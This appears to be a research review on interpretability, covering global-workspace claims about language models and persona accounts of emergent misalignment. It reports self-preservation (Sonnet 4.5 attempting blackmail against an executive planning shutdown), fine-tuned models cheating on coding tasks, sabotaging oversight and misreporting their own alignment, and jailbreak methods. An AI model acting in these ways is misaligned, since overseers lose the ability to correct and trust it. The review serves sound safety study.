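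Dehaene and Naccache also objected that an early draft didn't show ignition. In response, Gurnee and colleagues blended the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions. Activations in the early layers followed the proportions smoothly, but from about the start of the workspace layers they settled close to those for one country or the other. This resembles ignition, but the full activations also settled sharply, and the J-space did so only somewhat faster. The effect may therefore be a general property of the middle layers.

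Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study consciousness and moral status in AI, separate three claims that talk of a "workspace" tends to conflate. The weakest is that some representations are available for report and flexible use. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms controlling which representations enter and what effects they have. The strongest is that the stream also connects specialised modules, as in the original theory. They find strong evidence for the first claim and suggestive evidence for the second, but think a language model may consist of many overlapping circuits with no clear modules to connect. They also point out that researchers chose J-lens vectors for their effect on later outputs, so their large effects inside the network are unsurprising. Different vectors might produce these effects through quite different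 mechanisms.

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, is convinced that there is a "cognitive space" for intermediate results but takes no strong view on the comparison with the brain. He had expected something like it because a model that computes (3 + 4) × 2 in one pass has to store the 7 somewhere, and a shared format is efficient if many circuits might need it. This argument makes the space more plausible, but it also makes a successful swap weak evidence for global workspace theory in particular.

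With two colleagues, Nanda tried the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with openly available weights, and says he replicated the core claims. The details are more mixed:

- Swaps had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported.
- Instructions to hold something in mind had moderate success.
- The results on translation and spelling mistakes held up.
- The tests on planned rhymes and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of the experimenters' own errors or because the model is weaker.
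- On two-step facts, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept.

The last result matters most, because we would expect it if the vector for France already contained some of the vector for Paris. Nanda attributes the result to an easy set of questions, and the timing result on Sonnet 4.5 is evidence against such an overlap in that model. So the experiments on Qwen are better evidence that the model has readable intermediate concepts than that it reasons through them.

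Nanda is also cautious about experiments in which the model writes at length. In one, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the chance to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down, and removed the J-lens vectors for words such as "fake" and "scenario". The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs instead of none. Nanda notes that removing the vectors may have worked partly by making such words harder to write, which would alter everything the model wrote afterwards.

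In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted a task to ask for them. On tasks with no interruption, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The score rose to 0.22 when they removed 176 J-lens vectors for words about ethics and reflection. The workspace account predicted the drop in dishonesty, though Nanda thinks other theories could have predicted it too.

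### Is the J-space a level?

The J-space component is a macro-variable, but it describes only part of what the network does. After a swap, the J-space can represent the same language for a Spanish passage and a French one, yet the model still continues each passage in its original language. The J-space therefore fails conditional irrelevance as a description of the whole network. Global workspace theory likewise treats the workspace as one component alongside specialised processors. A global workspace description of the whole model would need variables for the other components and rules for how they interact with the workspace.

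The J-space does much better for a narrower purpose, such as predicting how a model reports a concept or uses it in a two-step inference. The last row of the table shows a direct test of unmapped variables, the ones a description leaves out. Changing the remainder had little or no effect once the concept's J-space values were fixed. But the test covers only changes related to the chosen concept, so other changes outside the J-space could still matter.

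Several comparisons tested the J-lens vectors against equally large sets of other directions. Gurnee and colleagues randomly rotated the whole set of J-lens vectors, keeping the angles between them, and found no comparably distinctive set of attention heads that copied the rotated vectors. The logit lens and the tuned lens, which researchers train to predict the model's final output, also have one vector per token. On all three Claude models, swaps along J-lens vectors changed answers more often than swaps along the vectors of either other lens. These results are good evidence that the J-lens vectors are not an arbitrary choice.

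J-lens vectors are probably not the best choice either. The J-lens has no vector for a concept that takes several tokens, such as photosynthesis. Gurnee and colleagues also tried a template lens, which builds a vector from the model's average activation just before it would say a given word. It did about as well as the J-lens on single-token concepts and much better on longer ones. Using it to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven changed the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. Swapping the J-lens vectors for the first tokens of their names did not. Butlin and colleagues suggest that the J-space partly overlaps with some truer workspace, in which case a swap might fail because of the lens even if the workspace hypothesis is correct.

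It is also doubtful that the J-space has closure, which would require its current contents to predict its later contents as well as the full activations do. There are signs of orderly change, as when Opus 4.5 had 21, 42 and 49 at the top of the lens in successive layers on the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. But the J-space is nearly empty in the first third of the network, so its first contents must come from elsewhere. Other information, such as the length of a line, can also enter from outside later, when a question calls for it. Gurnee and colleagues have not identified the mechanism that lets information in. Researchers could test closure within the middle layers by comparing a predictor that uses only the J-space with one that uses all the activations.

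## Personas as a level of description

Unlike the J-space, which covers only part of what a language model does, a persona is supposed to cover the whole assistant. On this view, the best way to predict what a chatbot will do is to describe a character that the network enacts, with traits such as honesty or malice. The traits are the macro-variables, and the rule connecting them is that a character with one trait is likely to have certain others.

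### From a sketch to a rule

Jan Kulveit's three-layer model is an informal version of the idea. He presents it as a deliberately anthropomorphic sketch, closer to psychology than to neuroscience. It is based on his long experience of talking to language models, mainly Claude. The surface layer consists of near-reflexes, such as stock cautions whenever a topic sounds sensitive. The character layer is a self-model that stays consistent because acting out of character would be improbable, as it is for a well-written character in a novel. The predictive ground layer, beneath both, predicts text of every kind, including the user's side of the conversation.

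Kulveit explains some model behavior as a conflict between layers. In a many-shot jailbreak, for instance, a user fills a very long prompt with invented dialogues in which an assistant answers harmful questions, and the model then answers one too. In Kulveit's account, the ground layer's prediction of how the text continues has overpowered the character. He also warns that language models may come to fit the scheme because people believe in it. The sketch includes no way to measure a layer or predict which one will prevail in a conflict, so it suggests hypotheses but is not yet testable as a level of description.

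In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) make two more definite claims, which they credit largely to earlier writers. The first is that a network learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, when it learns to predict text from books, forums and other documents. To predict what people will write, it has to model their beliefs and aims. The second is that post-training, in which developers train the network on conversations between a user and an assistant, refines one of these characters, the Assistant.

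The second claim comes with a rule. For any training example, ask what sort of character would give this response to this prompt. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character. Marks and colleagues compare this to Bayesian updating, though they think the strict version of the comparison is somewhat too strong:

P(character | example) ∝ P(character) × P(response | prompt, character)

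Suppose the odds are 99 to 1 that the Assistant is a conscientious programmer rather than a saboteur, and that a saboteur is ten times as likely as the programmer to write insecure code unasked. One example of insecure code reduces the odds to about 10 to 1, and a second makes them about even. After a third, the saboteur is about ten times as likely as the programmer. If the user had asked for insecure code, both characters would have written it, and the odds would still be 99 to 1.

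The persona account implies that training a model to write insecure code will also change its views on dictators, because saboteurs tend to have other vices. A feature-by-feature account has no such rule, so finding that training strengthened a feature for insecure code wouldn't imply any change in those views.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley and colleagues found this kind of change in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, training the finished model a little further, on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then sometimes recommended crimes or praised dictators when asked questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment, where "emergent" means only that the effect was unexpectedly broad. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20 per cent of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues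 had selected, and 6 per cent on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course.

Marks and colleagues also cite a harmless case, in which a model trained on archaic names for birds stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. They wrote after these results were known, so the results support their account less than successful predictions would.

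Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) got the same effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. They also got it by rewarding o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, for wrong answers. A reward carries far less information than an example answer, so the model is unlikely to have copied its broader misbehaviour from the training signal. Another character, such as a "bad boy persona", appeared in the written reasoning of some of these models.

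### Looking for the character inside the network

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents, trained on the model's activations for pre-training text:

1. They measured each latent's average activity on 44 test questions before and after harmful fine-tuning.
2. They kept the 1,000 latents whose activity had risen most.
3. They added each latent's direction to the original model's activations to see whether this caused misalignment, and subtracted it in the misaligned models to see whether they recovered.
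4. They examined the texts that most activated the ten latents with the strongest effects.

The latent with the strongest effect, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" latent, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that tell the model to play a role. Several others respond to sarcasm. The toxic persona latent's activity rose when just 5 per cent of the training data was bad, although misaligned answers appeared only at higher proportions (25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code). The interventions show that the latent affects behaviour. The evidence that it represents a character is weaker, since a latent for cruel or criminal content would respond to many of the same texts.

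OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, concerns latents whose activity fell in the misaligned models. The latent with the largest drop is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Restoring its activity brought misalignment below 1 per cent in all the misaligned models. However, many of the latents that could repair a misaligned model this way caused little misalignment when researchers suppressed them in the original model. This suggests that weakening one feature of the Assistant is often not enough to produce a misaligned persona.

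Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) started from traits, such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. For evil, they gave a model a system prompt (a set of standing instructions) telling it to be evil, then one telling it to be kind. The difference in its activations between the two prompts is a "persona vector" for evil. Marks and colleagues report that adding a vector produces its trait, and that prompts and training data both shift activations along the same vectors. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), a paper about training models against their own beliefs, the shift during fine-tuning correlated strongly with how much a model expressed the trait. Even training on maths problems with invalid solutions made models more evil by this measure.

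Nadaf looked for a persona structure that exists before any harmful training. In Qwen2.5-14B, an openly available model, Nadaf recorded the activations for a fixed response after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. The response was identical, so any difference in the activations had to come from the description of the speaker. The main directions of difference overlapped heavily across four unrelated subjects. When Nadaf removed these directions from the activations throughout a harmful fine-tune, none of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 27.7 per cent without the removal. Removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the persona directions to the original model made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned.

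This is close to a direct test of whether the persona causes the behaviour, but removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour in its training data. The directions may be necessary for learning to give bad answers at all, in which case the result doesn't show that they make bad behaviour learned in one subject spread to others. Nadaf also used only one model, which had already been through post-training, so the experiment doesn't show that the directions come from pre-training.

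One of Nadaf's results goes against the character account, which predicts that training on insecure code should cause less misalignment when the code has a stated educational purpose. Versions of the model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, while versions trained on the same code with that purpose stated did so 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time.

### When the character contradicts itself

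If harmful training installs a single malicious character, what the model says about itself should match what it does. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, tested this on six fine-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 32B. They described an aligned and a misaligned AI system to each version and asked which it resembled more. They also asked each version 350 other questions, ten times each, and counted the questions that drew at least one harmful answer.

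| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Questions with a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice, extreme sports, bad medical advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Legal advice | 0% | 92% |

The last three versions behaved harmfully but identified themselves as aligned. When the insecure-code version had to pick which of two answers was its own, it chose correctly 97 per cent of the time if its answer was harmless and 14 per cent of the time if it was harmful. Llama 3.1 70B showed a similar split between kinds of training data.

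A defender of the single-character account could reply that a malicious character would lie about itself. But then the account fits either result, so it needs another testable prediction. For example, features for deception should be active when these models call themselves aligned, and suppressing those features should change the answer. A preliminary analysis by Weckauff and colleagues favours another explanation. In each model, the direction for harmful behaviour was nearly at right angles to the direction for self-assessment, which suggests that training can change one without the other.

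Harmful training may also damage the network's ability to play characters. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had models from four families answer a moral questionnaire as each of 100 characters. GPT-4o chose an extreme rating 19 per cent of the time before fine-tuning, 73 per cent after training on insecure code, and 48 per cent after training on secure code. Across the four families, a measure of how repeatable the answers were fell by an average of 75 per cent after insecure code and 60 per cent after secure code, so fine-tuning of any kind seems to cause much of the instability.

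The models showed no detectable loss of general knowledge, so they hadn't simply become less capable. Marks and colleagues mainly describe fine-tuning as selecting from characters the model learned in pre-training. If fine-tuning also makes all these characters cruder, knowing what they were like beforehand is a less reliable guide to what the Assistant will become.

### A direction for bad answers

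*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for emergent misalignment, notes that it is still unclear why narrow training has such broad effects. One alternative to the persona account is that training strengthens a general tendency to give bad answers, without involving a character. Soligo and colleagues (2025) found some support for this. Models trained on different kinds of bad advice developed similar misalignment directions, mostly with cosine similarities above 0.8, where 1 means that two directions are the same and 0 that they are at right angles.

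In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that this similarity depends on the training data. In the open model Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77, while those from medical advice and insecure code averaged −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5 to 15.3 per cent. One universal direction therefore can't explain all these cases.

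They also found that training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, can cause broad misalignment. The persona account doesn't easily explain this, because people with odd taste in music aren't known for malice. In a Qwen model, the resulting direction had a similarity of 0.80 with the one from bad medical advice. A general push away from the Assistant's usual answers would explain these results better, and it would fit OpenAI's finding that restoring an Assistant feature repairs misaligned models. But it doesn't explain why training on old bird names should lead to nineteenth-century geography.

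Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by training models on equally wrong medical answers that imply different characters, such as a kind but ignorant doctor and one who wants to hurt patients. If training only strengthens a tendency to give bad answers, both models should change the same way. If it selects a character, the model trained on the kind doctor's answers should make mistakes in other subjects without becoming malicious.

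Wang and colleagues have some evidence of this sort. Models trained on cartoonishly wrong advice gave more satirical or absurd answers than models trained on subtly wrong advice, and a latent for sarcasm in fiction was more active in them. Adding the toxic persona latent to the original model made it recommend illegal acts more often but didn't increase factual errors, whereas adding a sarcasm latent did. So models can be misaligned in more than one way. But no fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched the pattern produced by adding any single latent, and a mixture of several characters would be harder to test than one.

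### Habits tied to a context

A model may instead learn habits that apply most strongly to prompts resembling its training data, with no stable character behind them. Li and colleagues tested this with 822 questions that real users had asked chatbots. Before the harmful training, they measured how far each question's activations were from the average for the training prompts. After training, questions closer to that average got more harmful answers, with a mean rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Each correlation was calculated from averages over groups of up to 20 questions, at the layer where it was strongest, so distance would predict the answer to a single question less well. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026) likewise found that activations from before the harmful training could predict how aligned each answer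 would be afterwards.

Format also affects misalignment. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by 52.5 per cent on average.

They also compared fine-tuned models with models merely prompted to be evil. If an evil persona explains the behavior of both, their harmful answers should follow the same pattern across questions. The table gives the correlation between distance from the insecure-code training data and how evil the answers were.

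| | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Olmo-3.1-32B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on insecure code | −0.86 | −0.64 | −0.65 | −0.84 |
| Told to be evil | −0.08 | −0.28 | −0.66 | 0.69 |
| Shown eight evil answers | 0.23 | −0.01 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning differs fundamentally from a change of persona. The correlation for models told to be evil is close to zero on average, but it varies widely between models. In Olmo, that instruction produced almost the same correlation as fine-tuning, while in Gemma it produced a strong correlation in the opposite direction.

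The comparison comes close to testing conditional irrelevance, which requires a macro-variable to have the same effects however it is set. A full test would first match the models on the strength of the persona. Here the average evil score was 28 out of 100 after fine-tuning and 50 with the evil instruction, so the persona may have differed in strength as well as in origin. The results do rule out the simplest account, in which fine-tuning turns on the same all-purpose evil character that an instruction does.

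Dubiński and colleagues (2026) provide further evidence for habits. According to *Knowingly Wrong*, they found that several remedies hid emergent misalignment from standard tests but left it intact on prompts that resembled the training context. One remedy was inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts explicitly ask for the bad behaviour. Marks and colleagues cite its success as evidence for their model, because we can infer little about a character from bad behaviour on request. If the misalignment remains in contexts that resemble training, that success is weaker evidence for their model than it seemed.

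Zhao and Wu (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, propose a compromise based on 120 fine-tuned models, in which a shared default persona influences behaviour in every context and local personas apply only in particular ones. Training that changes the default persona affects behaviour widely, while training that changes a local persona mostly affects its own context. They found that fine-tuning a model in its default context could make later training in other contexts spread further. Their account allows for both broad and narrow effects, but it replaces one macro-variable with many and needs a rule for when each persona is active.

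A question's similarity to the training data and the model's apparent character usually predict the same behavior, so researchers would need test questions for which the two predictions differ. They could give a model trained on insecure code ordinary programming tasks that offer no opportunity for sabotage, along with questions unrelated to code that would tempt a malicious character, such as what to do with absolute power. The habit account predicts more misbehavior on the programming tasks, while the persona account predicts more on the unrelated questions.

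In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found persona features in four open models and made up to 62 per cent of answers misaligned by adding single features. Fine-tuning on human-written texts related to those features did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial question-and-answer pairs made from the same content did. The pairs may work because they portray the Assistant as bad, or only because they look like the test questions. Another experiment could test this by attributing the same answers to a different named character. The Assistant should then stay mostly unchanged if the pairs work by portraying it as bad, but still become misaligned if they work because of their format.

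### Goals that belong to no persona

The Assistant might also be an incomplete description of the system because some of the system's goals might not belong to any character. Marks and colleagues set out a range of views. At one extreme, the network has alien goals of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask. At the other, the network only simulates characters, and any goals belong to them. In between, post-training might create a simple router that selects which character to enact.

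Their example of a router shows why this matters for safety. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to be well informed but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate a version of Alice who lies, or it could learn a router that switches to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. With the router, neither character is dishonest, so someone who checked Alice and Bob for dishonesty would find nothing wrong, even though the system as a whole misleads the user.

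Marks and colleagues also tested whether preferences affect text outside the Assistant's turn. They wrote a user message in which a coin flip would decide between a probability problem and a script for poisoning a city's water, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the message. The model assigned a probability of 88 per cent to "heads", which led to the harmless task, and 1 per cent to "tails". Across many versions of the test, the network before post-training usually assigned the two outcomes about equal odds. The preference might belong to the network itself, or the Assistant's traits might be affecting text that another character is supposed to be writing. Suppressing the Assistant's features during the user's turn would help to distinguish these explanations. If the preference remained, those features could not be its only source.

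To test for a router, researchers could reward a model for something no single persona wants, such as keeping users talking, and then track which persona is active. A router should switch personas when that increases the reward, even if nothing in the conversation makes the new persona more plausible.

### Persona variables over time

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, provide the best measurements of how well a persona variable predicts behaviour from one subject to another. They trained five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers in one subject, using many different settings, and measured how often such answers appeared there and elsewhere. The two rates roughly follow a line:

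z(other subject) = α + β z(trained subject)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 16 per cent becomes −1, 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes 1. If β is 0.5, raising the rate in the trained subject from 50 to 84 per cent might raise it in another subject from 16 to 31 per cent. For a model left out of the fit, the line typically explained 67 per cent of the variation for unsafe answers and 94 per cent for sycophantic ones. The rates measure only behaviour, so even Friedman and Duede, who doubt that researchers should start from a model's internals, could use this result.

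A single variable behind both rates would explain such a line. But for unsafe answers, the slope changed when Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three layers. Between medical and do-it-yourself advice, it was 0.63 for the earliest three layers and 0.37 for the last three. Two models can therefore be equally unsafe on medical questions but differ on the rest, so a single number for how unsafe a model has become omits something that affects its behaviour. A single number describes sycophancy better, because the choice of layers made little difference and the rate was about the same in every subject, as expected of a character trait.

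Changes that should not matter can also have large effects. When Li and colleagues added one or a few random tokens to the end of a question, scores for how evil the answers were varied by an average of 52 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model. Marks and colleagues discuss similar cases, such as nonsense strings that defeat a model's safety training, and suggest that these exploit bugs in how the network renders the Assistant. If they are right, the explanation lies in details that a description of the character leaves out.

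There is less evidence about long conversations. Lu and colleagues (2025) found an "Assistant Axis", a direction in the activations with the Assistant at one end, close to helpful professionals. According to Marks and colleagues, emotional conversations could move a model away from that end, and its behaviour became less like the Assistant's as it moved. The axis therefore tracks a change that a fixed character description would miss. But none of these experiments tests the axis for closure, which would require comparing how well the axis and the full activations predict this change.

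Agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks with tools, is harder still to assess, because most of the experiments score answers to single questions. Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems. It gave no misaligned answers on their main test, but it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. The toxic persona latent was also more active than before, so it could have served as a warning where the main test did not. The experiment doesn't show whether the latent could also have predicted which tasks the model would cheat on, or when during a task.
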